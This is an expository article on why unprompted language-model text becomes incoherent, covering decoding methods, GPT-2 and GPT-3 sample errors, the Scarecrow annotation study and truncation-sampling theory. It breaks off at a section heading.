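# Incoherence in Unprompted Language Model Text, and How Readers Detect Machine-Written News

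## Language models, sampling and prompts

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that could come next in a text. To produce new writing, the program runs repeatedly, each time adding one chosen piece to the text. Without a prompt, the large models of 2019 and 2020 wrote sentences that were mostly grammatical but contradicted each other, changed subject and reported events that never took place. Such models could also write news articles that readers had trouble telling from human work if the prompt was a headline or an opening paragraph. Researchers have since tried to explain why the unprompted text is incoherent, and to measure how well people and other programs recognise machine-written news. Both kinds of research rely on the same methods, most of which are simple arithmetic.

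### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After one of these words is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next token.

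Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. For a text x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ,

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Any error lies in the model's estimates of the separate factors. The formula has no term for a plan of the document, for who is speaking or for what is true, so whatever grip a model has on such things has to show up in the probabilities of single tokens.

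Training sets those probabilities. At each position in a real document, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, called the log-loss, equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty rises as the probability falls, from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 4.6 at 0.01. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty, and repeats the process over an enormous quantity of text. Throughout training the context is the original human text, even where the model's own prediction would have been wrong, but during generation the context fills up with the model's own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

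The average log-loss also serves as a test score, usually in the form of perplexity:

perplexity(x) = p(x)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0025, the inverse of that is 400, and the fourth root of 400 is about 4.5, which is the text's perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens at each step. A text that the model predicted with complete certainty would have a perplexity of 1. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 35.8 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. Jurafsky and Martin warn that scores from two models are hard to compare if the models split text into tokens differently.

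Perplexity measures predictability, not quality. A page that repeats one sentence has low perplexity because it is very easy to predict. For this reason, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that good generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, rather than the lowest attainable.

### Choosing a token

The model supplies only probabilities, and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks a token from them. The rule can always take the most likely token (greedy decoding) or look several steps ahead for a likely sequence (beam search), but for open-ended writing most people draw tokens at random, an idea that Jurafsky and Martin trace to Claude Shannon in 1948. The methods differ in how closely they follow the model's probabilities.

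In this invented example, a model with a vocabulary of five tokens continues the words "The mayor opened the new". The pure sampling column below shows the model's probabilities for the next token, and the other columns show how three common methods change them.

| Next token | Pure sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 40% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 42.1% |
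| school | 30% | 31.6% | 35.3% | 31.6% |
| library | 15% | 7.9% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| hospital | 10% | 3.5% | 0% | 10.5% |
| sandwich | 5% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

Pure sampling draws each token at exactly the probability the model gives it, so the mayor opens a new sandwich one time in twenty.

Temperature reshapes the whole distribution. The program divides the model's raw scores by a number τ before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At τ = 0.5, the program squares every probability and rescales, which favors likely tokens over unlikely ones without removing any. A τ of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and a higher τ flattens it, making unlikely tokens more likely.

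Top-k and nucleus sampling are both forms of truncated sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, discards the rest and rescales. With k = 3 it removes the sandwich, but it also removes the hospital, which was a good continuation. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Here the running total is 40%, 70%, 85%, 95%, so a threshold of 90% keeps four tokens. After "The Statue of", where "Liberty" alone might have a probability of 95%, the same threshold would keep only that token, while top-k with k = 3 would also keep two bad ones. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling because of this flexibility.

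The tail of the distribution consists of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely at a given step but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. Holtzman and colleagues blame this tail for the incoherence of purely sampled text, whereas methods that search for the likeliest text tend to produce repetition.

### The models in the older studies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest of its four versions has 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the smallest has 117 million. Radford and colleagues trained it on WebText, which they built from pages linked on the discussion site Reddit. They kept only links with at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that other users had found the page interesting or funny. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had a little over 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes of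 text, with no links from after December 2017. Only some of the pages are news, and the rest range from regional history to fashion blogs and an explanation of how the ghosts in Pac-Man move.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed malicious uses the company could imagine, with misleading news articles first, followed by impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. OpenAI began with a much smaller version, added the 345-million-parameter one in May, and shared the larger two with selected partners. It released the full model in November 2019. By then others had published larger models, and OpenAI said it was releasing the full version partly to help people detect GPT-2's output.

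Also in 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues presented GROVER, a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 and, in its largest version, the same number of parameters. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 web domains. GROVER writes an article to fit a given source, date, author names and headline. It can also write a new headline for an article it has finished.

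GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Users could give it a task by putting a few worked examples before the new case, without training it further. To generate news articles for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it three sample articles, followed by the title and subtitle of the article it was to write.

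GPT-2, GROVER and GPT-3 are all base models, trained only to predict the next token. They are far less capable than the models people use now, and findings about them describe the technology of 2019 and 2020. Studies from 2023 onwards mostly use chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are also trained to follow instructions.

### Empty starts and prompts

The chain rule begins with p(x₁), the probability of a first token with nothing before it. In practice, the model is given a special marker before that token. When developers prepare training text, they join many documents into one stream and mark the boundaries. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the model Gopher, describes one method. An excerpt is cut from each document and given a start marker and an end marker, then ten excerpts are joined and the result is split into sequences of 2,048 tokens. The text after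 a boundary is normally unrelated to the text before it. A model trained on such a stream therefore learns to treat the marker as the start of a new document, which may be of any kind found in the training data.

According to *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026), GPT-2 uses the same token to mark the start and end of a text in the widely used Hugging Face software, which adds it to the front of a text only on request. To draw an unconditional sample, a researcher gives the model only this token, samples the next token, appends it, and repeats until the marker appears again or the text reaches a set length. The first few tokens do little to determine what kind of text follows. A text that begins with "The" could become a recipe, a match report or an obituary, and random sampling determines which.

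Some programs continue past the end marker. The experiment in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* ran for a fixed number of steps, whether or not an end marker appeared. Such a sample can run past the end of one document into the beginning of another, so an abrupt change of subject in raw output may not be a model error.

A conditional sample is computed the same way, except that the researcher supplies the first m tokens. The model computes p(xₘ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₘ) and continues from there. If the prompt is an opening paragraph about a port strike, it remains in the context at every later step, as long as it fits within the model's limit (1,024 tokens for GPT-2). It makes words such as "dockers" and "unions" more likely, along with the sober phrasing of a news report. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in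 its data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and found that it could do poorly on technical subjects.

Most of the famous GPT-2 text was generated from prompts. For the side-by-side samples in their appendix, Radford and colleagues gave the model 768 tokens of a real web page and had it write 256 more, using top-k sampling with k = 40. OpenAI's announcement showed hand-picked continuations, also generated with top-k sampling. Neither set of samples shows much about what the model writes without a prompt under pure sampling.

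A headline is a much shorter prompt than a paragraph, but it still sets the subject and genre. Zellers and colleagues found that GROVER's perplexity on real article bodies fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points when the model also received the source, date, authors and headline. Even a few characters can change the task. Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to produce rough summaries by adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") to the end of an article, and its summary score dropped by 6.4 points without it.

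A base model continues an instruction like any other text, whereas a chat model responds to it. Given "Write a report on the flood", a base model might produce a second exercise from the same school worksheet. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it first on instructions paired with good responses, and then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Chat services also put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, in front of whatever the user types. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. Even a very short question follows several pages of text, so an ordinary user of a chat service does not draw unconditional samples in the sense that applies to GPT-2.

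### Machine-written, false, deceptive

OpenAI's worry about misleading news conflates three questions: whether a program wrote a text, whether the text is false, and whether somebody means it to deceive. Machine-written text can be true, as when a newspaper's software compiles an accurate football report from the score sheet. An unconditional sample about an imaginary earthquake is false, but nobody intends it to deceive unless someone posts it as news. People wrote propaganda long before language models existed, and Zellers and colleagues believed in 2019 that people still wrote most online disinformation.

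Language models easily produce falsehoods because log-loss rewards agreement with the training text and, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, nothing in training enforces truth. Radford and colleagues list the answers to factual questions to which GPT-2 gave its highest probabilities. The list includes the false answer that California is the largest American state by land area, at 59%, and the correct answer that Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*, at 83%. Knowing that GPT-2 wrote both answers does not help a reader tell which is true.

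Intent is even harder to infer from a text, because it belongs to whoever publishes the text. An article that is harmless in a research dataset becomes disinformation when someone puts it unchanged on a counterfeit news site.

Research on fake news does not always separate deception from machine authorship. Zellers and colleagues define fake news as articles containing purposefully false information, but their detector sorts articles into "Human" and "Machine". To test it, they used GROVER to write new bodies for news articles from April 2019 and mixed these with human-written news from the same month. A detector with a perfect score on that test would pass a lie written by a person and flag a true report written by a machine. Treating machine authorship as a stand-in for deception was perhaps defensible in 2019, when few honest publishers had any use for such a model, but it becomes less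 so as ordinary writers take up the same tools.

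## What goes wrong in the samples themselves

In the appendix to the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues printed five real web pages, each with one continuation by the smallest GPT-2 and one by the largest. They did not pick the samples for quality. The long prompts and top-k sampling made the task fairly easy for the models.

One of the pages is a history of a company of Union soldiers in the American Civil War. It breaks off partway through a sentence about William Collins, a deserter whom the army caught after three years and put on trial. In the largest model's continuation, the court sentences Collins "to be shot for desertion", but he remains on active duty. The next paragraph is about a Captain James J. Dall. The model dates his birth to 1829, "during the Revolution", although the American Revolution ended in 1783. He joins his father in the army in 1836, at age seven. One of his brothers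 is also named James. He serves in the Peninsula Campaign of 1863 (the real one took place in 1862), where he commands a company of 23 along with 54 heavy mortars and a gunboat. In 1865 he is still Captain Dall, and two years later he is promoted to second lieutenant, two ranks below captain.

The ranks, dates and unit numbers in this sample are inconsistent with one another. Almost all of the English is good, and the details are the kind that belong in a regimental history and appear where a reader would expect them.

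The smallest model continued the same page. In its version, Collins is discharged from the military and is back with his company in the next sentence. He is a native of New York who later "returned home to England". The model then produces the marker that ends a document and begins a news report with "MOSCOW, July 5 (Reuters)". The report cites "U.K.-based Russian state media" among its sources for a claim that Moscow supports President Trump's plan for a wall on the Mexican border while calling it a "military coup". The jump from the Civil War to Moscow is normal for a model trained on documents joined end to end, but the muddle inside the report is not.

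Both continuations began from several hundred words of human writing. OpenAI also published raw samples that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, and its project page, *gpt 2*, lists three sets of them: pure sampling, temperature 0.7, and top-k with k = 40. Misra's *gpt2samples* (2019), a software package for browsing these files, prints the opening of sample 250 from the temperature 0.7 set. The first line begins "This question already has an answer here", the notice that some question-and-answer sites put above duplicate questions. The next line of text introduces "a basic question regarding text editing". It is followed by lines containing only "(A)", then "(B)", then "(A)" again. The full sample is 213 lines long.

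The first few words the model generated in this sample established a genre, and the model then reproduced that genre's layout, including the labels for empty options. Captain Dall's biography at least has a subject, a period and a setting, because a human author supplied them. But one sample proves little about unconditional text, and a temperature of 0.7 makes repetition more likely than pure sampling does.

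### Kinds of error

OpenAI listed three weaknesses when it announced GPT-2: repetitive text, unnatural changes of topic, and failures of "world modeling", such as fires that burn under water. The errors in the printed samples can be sorted into more specific types.

Some errors are factual, and a reader can catch them only by knowing the facts. Given a page about Muslim Spain and the heading "Reconquista and Imperial era", the largest GPT-2 credits the Christian reconquest to a victory by "Ferdinand IX" at the Battle of Poitiers in March 1189. Spain never had a Ferdinand IX, and Poitiers is in France. The same sentence mentions Saladin's conquest of Jerusalem in 1187, which is correctly dated but has nothing to do with Spain. A few lines later the model correctly ends the Reconquista in 1492, and it states the true and false dates in the same style.

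Readers can spot a self-contradiction without outside knowledge if they remember the earlier text. The smallest model, writing about clothes, calls something "a low budget item" and adds that "they can be very expensive". When Radford and colleagues had the largest model summarize a news article about private submarines, it gave one vessel a maximum depth of 984 feet but also described it as "capable of diving to the bottom of the ocean". They produced these summaries with k = 2, so contradictions evidently occur even when the model chooses between only two tokens at each step.

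Some samples describe impossible events, which break rules that everybody knows. In the smallest model's history of Spain, the Danube runs from Gibraltar into the south of the country until the Roman army destroys it, all on the same day. The largest model's cake recipe includes advice not to use raw sugar "until it's cooled down".

People, places and things also change identity. The smallest model makes "King Alfred II of Sweden" the successor to an emperor of Naples. In the largest model's well-known story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the animals have a "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next. A "lost race of people" among their supposed ancestors later becomes a lost alien race. The news summaries contain smaller errors of this kind, such as the wrong number of cars in a crash or a logo on a hat instead of a shirt.

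Samples can switch topics quickly. Radford and colleagues drew six continuations of the cake recipe, each only 128 tokens long, and one moves from cake to a rule about substituting ingredients and then to a "really cute card with cute little kittens on". They observed a slower drift with the Gettysburg Address, which appears about 40 times in WebText. When they gave GPT-2 the first sentence and a half, greedy decoding reproduced the speech. With pure sampling, the model began by copying the speech but drifted into other text in a similar style, typically within 100 to 200 tokens.

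Some samples repeat a word within a phrase, such as "My preferred color of color". Some make circular statements, such as that the Reconquista era resumes "when the Reconquista lasted from 1229 to 1492". Others repeat the same few lines for whole pages.

These kinds overlap. Dall's promotion is a self-contradiction only to readers who remember that he was a captain; others will take it as an ordinary event. The model did not copy most of its material from its training data, WebText. Radford and colleagues found that in most samples, less than 1% of the eight-word sequences also occurred in WebText. The median was 2.6% for real web pages that the model had not seen.

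### Why each sentence reads well alone

Any rank can grammatically follow the words "he was promoted to", but which ranks make sense depends on the word "Captain" several sentences earlier. In most of the errors above, a word similarly fits its own sentence but clashes with something farther away, so a reader who takes one sentence at a time sees nothing wrong.

The same effect is easy to produce by hand. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) presents a set of deliberately damaged human texts. In one, "You may opt out at any time" becomes "You may opt in at any time". In another, a speaker who had praised physical education praises chess strategy instead. Both altered sentences are correct English, and readers can detect the errors only from the surrounding text. The damage also includes contradictions, broken transitions and repeated sentences,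 so the faults that readers saw in GPT-2 are still used as test material seven years later.

A sentence can be grammatical but meaningless. *Improving Language Generation with Sentence Coherence Objective* (2020) quotes advice generated by GPT-2 that readers who operate an airbag "to fight off an airplane" should identify "the shoe blade with a blood test". The sentence correctly combines an opening "when" clause, a main clause and an "if" clause.

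Language models also sometimes connect clauses incorrectly. Words such as "because" and "however" signal a particular relation between two statements. Ko and Li (2020), in *Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2*, found that those relations did not always hold in the model's output. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of texts, brought the output closer to what human readers expected.

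An incoherent text can still consist mostly of grammatical sentences. *Generating Narrative Text in a Switching Dynamical System* (2020) provides a rough count from 20 very short stories, written by a much smaller system, that crowd workers had judged incoherent. Only 9 of the 60 generated sentences were ungrammatical, but 16 of the stories had endings that did not connect properly with what came before, and 14 contained sentences that strayed somewhat from those around them.

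### Counting errors with Scarecrow

Examples like these don't show how often each error occurs. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) set out to count the errors with a scheme called Scarecrow. They gave GPT-2 (smallest and largest versions), GROVER and GPT-3 the first sentence of news articles from January 2020, and each model wrote a continuation of 80 to 145 tokens. The rest of the original article served as the human version.

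Ten crowd workers then read each paragraph without knowing who or what had written it. They highlighted every problem, chose one of ten labels for it, rated its severity and explained what was wrong. All of them had first passed a paid training course with a score of at least 90 out of 100. They produced 13,056 annotations of 1,308 paragraphs, with 41,862 highlighted passages.

The table gives the ten labels. The counts are averages for 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, adding up the marks of all ten readers.

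| Label | Example | Marks in 50 GPT-3 paragraphs | Trend as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | Justin Trudeau as Japan's prime minister | 14 | Fell |
| Commonsense | A spa that stitches dresses | 39 | Fell |
| Incoherent | A map of cheese toast, drawn on toast | 97 | Fell |
| Off-prompt | Record growth in the prompt, a 10% slump in the continuation | 167 | No further gain at GPT-3 |
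| Grammar and usage | "emoticons" for "emotions" | 126 | No further gain at GPT-3 |
| Bad math | £1,000 converted to $18,868 | 9 | No further gain at GPT-3 |
| Self-contradiction | A mall furloughs staff but will not cut their hours | 61 | Rose, lower in human text |
| Redundant | Getting rid of "clutter and clutter-filled spaces" | 115 | Rose, lower in human text |
| Needs Google | A named director of a little-known foundation | 483 | Highest in human text |
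| Technical jargon | "photovoltaic" | 101 | Highest in human text |

The last two labels mark passages that a reader could not understand or verify without help, rather than errors. Real news articles contain many such passages.

Self-contradiction became more common in larger models. Dou and colleagues suggest that this is because the smallest GPT-2 rarely produced a statement clear enough to contradict. One of its paragraphs was off-prompt or incoherent throughout. A model must stay on a subject for a few sentences before its text can contradict itself, so this error can become more common as the writing improves.

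Repetition changed in character as well as quantity. The smallest GPT-2 repeated individual words, as in dogs that "are starting to start". GPT-3 repeated itself about as often but at greater length, restating one idea in slightly different words, as in advice to think not about how to be more productive but about "how you can be productive right now". This kind of repetition is harder to spot because each sentence adds a little meaning.

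The decoding method mattered nearly as much as the model. Dou and colleagues ran GPT-3 at several temperatures and nucleus thresholds, with and without a frequency penalty, which lowers the raw score of a token each time it appears:

new score = old score − α × (number of times the token has already appeared)

With α = 1 and a temperature of 1, the penalty lowers the score of a token that has occurred five times by five points, which divides its odds against an unused token by about 148. Without the penalty, greedy decoding made GPT-3 so repetitive that readers marked more errors in its text than in that of the far smaller GPT-2. Adding the penalty to greedy decoding gave the best result of all the settings, and readers marked about as few errors as in human articles. At more random settings, GPT-3 strayed from the prompt more often but repeated itself less.

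One of the researchers reread 160 of the marked errors, half from the best GPT-3 setting and half from human articles. After adjusting for how common each type of error was, the team estimated that 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's text were real, compared with 9% of those marked in the human text. Since the total numbers of marked errors were similar, GPT-3 had made roughly five times as many real errors.

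Individual readers also missed a great deal, even though they were trained and paid and the paragraphs were only about a hundred words long. Self-contradiction is one of the most telling faults in machine text, but on average one reader marked only 9% of the words that at least one of the other nine had marked as self-contradictory. For redundancy, the figure was 35%.

Every Scarecrow paragraph continued a human-written first sentence, and none was long enough to lose coherence over several pages. The study therefore probably understates the problems in long unconditional samples.

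### Near-empty prompts in 2026

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) examines text that models newer than GPT-3 wrote with almost no guidance. It uses 256,000 samples from 16 models in the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families, which were released in 2024 and 2025 and range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Unlike GPT-2, which is a base model, these models had also been trained to follow instructions or to reason step by step.

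Such models normally receive text inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. With the template, a prompt such as "Let's think step by step." tends to elicit a short question about what the user wants to think through. Kwon and Zou removed the template and gave each model one of 36 short prompts that name no subject, such as "Actually,", "This article presents" or a single question mark. They sampled at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and let each text run up to 4,096 tokens.

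Most of the output was reportedly coherent and meaningful. It covered more than a hundred fields, and the most common kinds of text differed by model family. More than half of GPT-OSS's output was programming or mathematics, Llama's most common output was fiction and other literary text, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

The failure they measured was repetition. They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred at least five times in a row and those repeats filled at least 5% of the output. By that test, 6.8% of all samples were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. In more than 96% of these cases, the loop continued until the model reached the length limit. Loops often started late, on average after 6,314 characters for Qwen and 6,922 for GPT-OSS, which is a thousand words or more of ordinary text. DeepSeek's loops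 started sooner, after about 3,000 characters.

The repeated text often came from the models' later training. Polite stock phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know" appeared in more than a quarter of the degenerate samples from GPT-OSS and Qwen. One GPT-OSS sample repeats a thank-you and a wish for a fantastic day over and over.

These figures do not apply directly to unconditional samples. Nucleus sampling removes the least likely tokens, and even a prompt that names no subject influences the text. Openings like "This article presents" produced more text about medicine and biology than the others did. Kwon and Zou also dropped 3.8% of the samples because the model that sorted texts by subject could not label them, and these may have included some of the least coherent samples.

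Most importantly, they counted loops but not falsehoods or contradictions. Captain Dall's biography would pass their test because no phrase in it occurs five times in a row. Recent models write long, orderly text from prompts as short as one word, which GPT-2 could seldom do, but nobody in this study checked how much of that text is true.

### Hand-picked samples and the limits of reading

The unicorn story was the best of ten attempts, so readers cannot tell from it alone how often the model writes well. A model that writes a good sample only one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one in ten attempts. If it succeeds half the time, as OpenAI estimated for GPT-2 on familiar subjects, the chance is 99.9%.

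OpenAI wrote that a good sample took "a few tries", and a footnote to the announcement conceded that the company had chosen the examples by hand but said they were "not too unrepresentative". Selection can also favor bad samples, because obvious errors are more quotable than competent text. One sample describes a captain rising to second lieutenant, which is a lower rank. That is much more quotable than the largest GPT-2's page of advice on what to wear with sneakers, which comes from the same appendix and has a slip of grammar but few other faults.

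The remedy is to draw samples at random and count the errors. In 2019 OpenAI released 500,000 random samples from each size of GPT-2, half generated without truncation and half with top-k sampling, along with 250,000 real WebText pages for comparison. Anyone who doubts that a quoted sample is typical can read a few dozen of the GPT-2 samples.

Even with a random sample, readers can judge factual claims only by what they already know. Dou and colleagues told their readers not to look anything up, so they labeled an invented official with a plausible title "Needs Google", which did not count as an error. More than a third of all marks on GPT-3's paragraphs had that label. Some of those claims were presumably true and others false, but readers cannot tell which by close reading alone.

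Readers also have trouble telling why a passage is incoherent. Many of the passages that Scarecrow's readers marked in human articles were links and advertisements left in by the program that extracted the text from the web page. GPT-3 sometimes wrote a stray "Which?" after a vague noun, apparently because Wikipedia's editors tag vague phrases that way. A sentence unrelated to those around it may come from an unlucky draw during sampling, the start of a new document, or an accurate imitation of a messy web page, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

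## The theory of why sampling word by word produces incoherent text

Sampling word by word does not in itself make a text incoherent. By the chain rule, the probability of a document is exactly the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. If a model's probabilities matched those of human writing at every step, pure sampling would therefore produce documents as coherent as human ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make the same point about training. The log-loss of a document is the sum of the log-losses of its tokens, so training on next tokens and training on whole documents have the same objective. Their one reservation is about computation, since a finished book can be produced one word at a time, but writing it usually takes many rounds of revision.

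The theory has to explain where the errors in a model's probabilities lie, and why a model with a good average score still has enough of them to make a page incoherent.

### Small errors in the tail

The last step of a language model turns a raw score u for each token into a probability, using the softmax formula:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The exponential of any number is positive, so every token in the vocabulary gets some probability in every context, even "sandwich" after "The Statue of".

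Training does little to remove this leftover probability. If a model gave a token zero probability and that token then appeared in the training text, the log-loss would be infinite, whereas leaving too much probability on bad tokens raises the loss only slightly. Suppose that at every step 1% of the probability sits on tokens that could not sensibly come next. The good tokens then share 99% instead of 100%, and the loss rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log-loss with the natural logarithm). For a model with an average loss of 3 nats, the loss would rise to 3.01 and the perplexity from 20.1 to 20.3.

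The same 1% matters far more when the model writes. The chance that a passage of 200 tokens contains at least one bad token is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the average passage contains two.

| Probability on bad tokens at each step | Extra loss per token | Chance of a bad token in 200 | Chance of a bad token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 nats | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 nats | 18% | 63% |
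| 0.01% | 0.0001 nats | 2% | 10% |

This calculation simplifies by assuming the same risk at every step. It also covers only the first bad token. Some bad tokens are harmless, such as an odd adjective that doesn't affect the next sentence, but others make further errors more likely through exposure bias.

Human writers also use unlikely words, and under log-loss a model does best when the total probability it gives to such words roughly matches how often they occur. But a person who writes an unexpected word chooses one that fits, such as the name of a local river. When a model spreads 1% of its probability over thousands of unlikely tokens and samples one of them, that token usually doesn't fit at all.

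Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the leftover probability as a form of smoothing. The term comes from n-gram models, an older kind of language model that counts how often each word followed the previous few words in the training text. Most combinations never occur there, so developers added a little probability to every word by hand to keep the loss finite. Hewitt and colleagues propose that neural models end up doing something similar without anyone adding it:

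model's distribution = λ × (true distribution) + (1 − λ) × (nearly uniform distribution)

The weight λ is close to 1. They suggest the hedging may come from how developers train large models, often with a single pass through the data. Each adjustment then uses text that is new to the model, and new text always contains some surprises.

Hewitt and colleagues drew unconditional samples from a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, to show how much harm smoothing can do. Without smoothing, the model produced fluent text about the flight controller of a small drone, though it ended with "everyone involved lived to sing another day". With uniform smoothing, a sample about a medical disorder was coherent until the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four in training. The rest was a string of unrelated words and fragments, including "Volvo" and "prostate".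 The unseen combination had created a four-word history that never occurred in training, so the model could only draw from the uniform distribution.

Neural models are less fragile. Hewitt and colleagues note that such a model can learn that "home" may appear where it has seen "house", so it can still draw on what it has learned when the history is unfamiliar. This may be why GPT-2's samples wander from one subject to another but seldom become word salad. The smoothing formula is also an idealization. It requires the leftover probability to be spread almost evenly, and it assumes less smoothing in contexts where many next words are plausible, which Hewitt and colleagues call probably their most tenuous assumption.

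### What truncation can guarantee

If the smoothing picture is right, with λ at least 0.8 and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a bad token can have a probability of at most about 0.2 / 50,257, or 4 in a million. A person might have written any token above that limit, so a decoding method could safely keep it. Nucleus sampling is much stricter in some contexts. After "Donald" at the start of a document, the large GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so a threshold of 95% removes every other token, including the surnames of other Donalds. Hewitt and colleagues proposed removing a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to the other options.

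Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved when a threshold removes every token that should have had zero probability. Their proof makes no use of the smoothing formula. It assumes only that the model never underestimates a token too badly: for some number δ, each token's model probability is at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. The rest follows from the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Take a token i whose true probability is zero. The other tokens have a true total of 1, so the model gives them at least e^(−δ) in total, which leaves

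p(token i) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)

A decoding method that keeps only tokens with a probability above 1 − e^(−δ) therefore discards every impossible token. If the model always gives a token at least 90% of its true probability, the threshold is 10%. In the example of the mayor who opened the new bridge, school or library, this threshold removes "sandwich". It also removes "hospital", which has a probability of exactly 10%. Finlayson and colleagues stress that any threshold discards some good tokens.

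The theorem's weak point is its assumption about δ. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a threshold of around 0.0009 for their own method. For the proof to cover that threshold, the model could never underestimate any token's probability by more than about 0.09%, which no real model is likely to achieve. The theorem therefore explains how truncation could work, but its proof does not cover the settings people use. Finlayson and colleagues also acknowledge that the "true probability" of a token is unclear for natural language, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a substitute.

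Finlayson and colleagues also identify one source of error that more training would not remove. GPT-2 condenses the context into a list of roughly a thousand numbers, then uses one fixed linear map to compute scores for its whole vocabulary from that list. The scores cannot vary independently, so the model cannot produce some patterns of probability, a limitation called the softmax bottleneck. This can make a bad token more probable than a good one, and then no probability threshold can exclude the bad token while keeping the good one. Finlayson and colleagues built a decoding method that uses the map to work out which tokens might have a true probability of zero. In one comparison with a threshold method, human judges preferred the new method's text 43% of the time and the older method's 38%, with the rest ties. In another, at a stricter setting, the two methods did almost equally well.

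Even perfect truncation would leave a lot of nonsense, because a nonzero true probability means only that some writer might continue the text that way. A cutoff also can't stop Captain Dall from being "promoted" to second lieutenant, a lower rank, unless the model's probabilities already reflect his earlier rank.

### Why the likeliest words do not make the best text

Greedy decoding and beam search avoid unlikely tokens, but they tend to produce loops. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the reason lies in how people communicate. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, they argue that people avoid stating the obvious, so someone with something to say has to use words the listener could not have predicted. On this view, a text made of the most predictable word at every step is unlike human writing because it gives the reader no new information. They concluded that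 larger models trained on the same word-by-word objective were unlikely to solve the problem.

Ordinary human text would differ from the most probable text even if people never avoided stating the obvious, so Grice's maxims can at most explain the size of the difference. A biased coin illustrates this. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but the probability of that sequence is about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, and real sequences nearly always contain around 40 tails.

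The conjecture also fits some kinds of writing better than others. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compared decoding methods on five tasks. In translation and summarization, more probable text was generally better. In stories and unconditional samples, quality fell as probability rose, at least over part of the range. Translators presumably follow Grice's maxims as much as novelists do, so a general human habit cannot explain this contrast. It probably comes from how much freedom each task allows. A German sentence has only a few good English translations, whereas a story prompt has countless good continuations, and the most probable ones are bland. However, the study used different models for different tasks, with GPT-2 only for stories and unconditional text, so some of the contrast may come from the models.

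Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that greedy decoding caused fewer problems in modern models. This counts against the pessimistic forecast, although many newer models have also had training beyond next-token prediction.

### What an average over tokens teaches first

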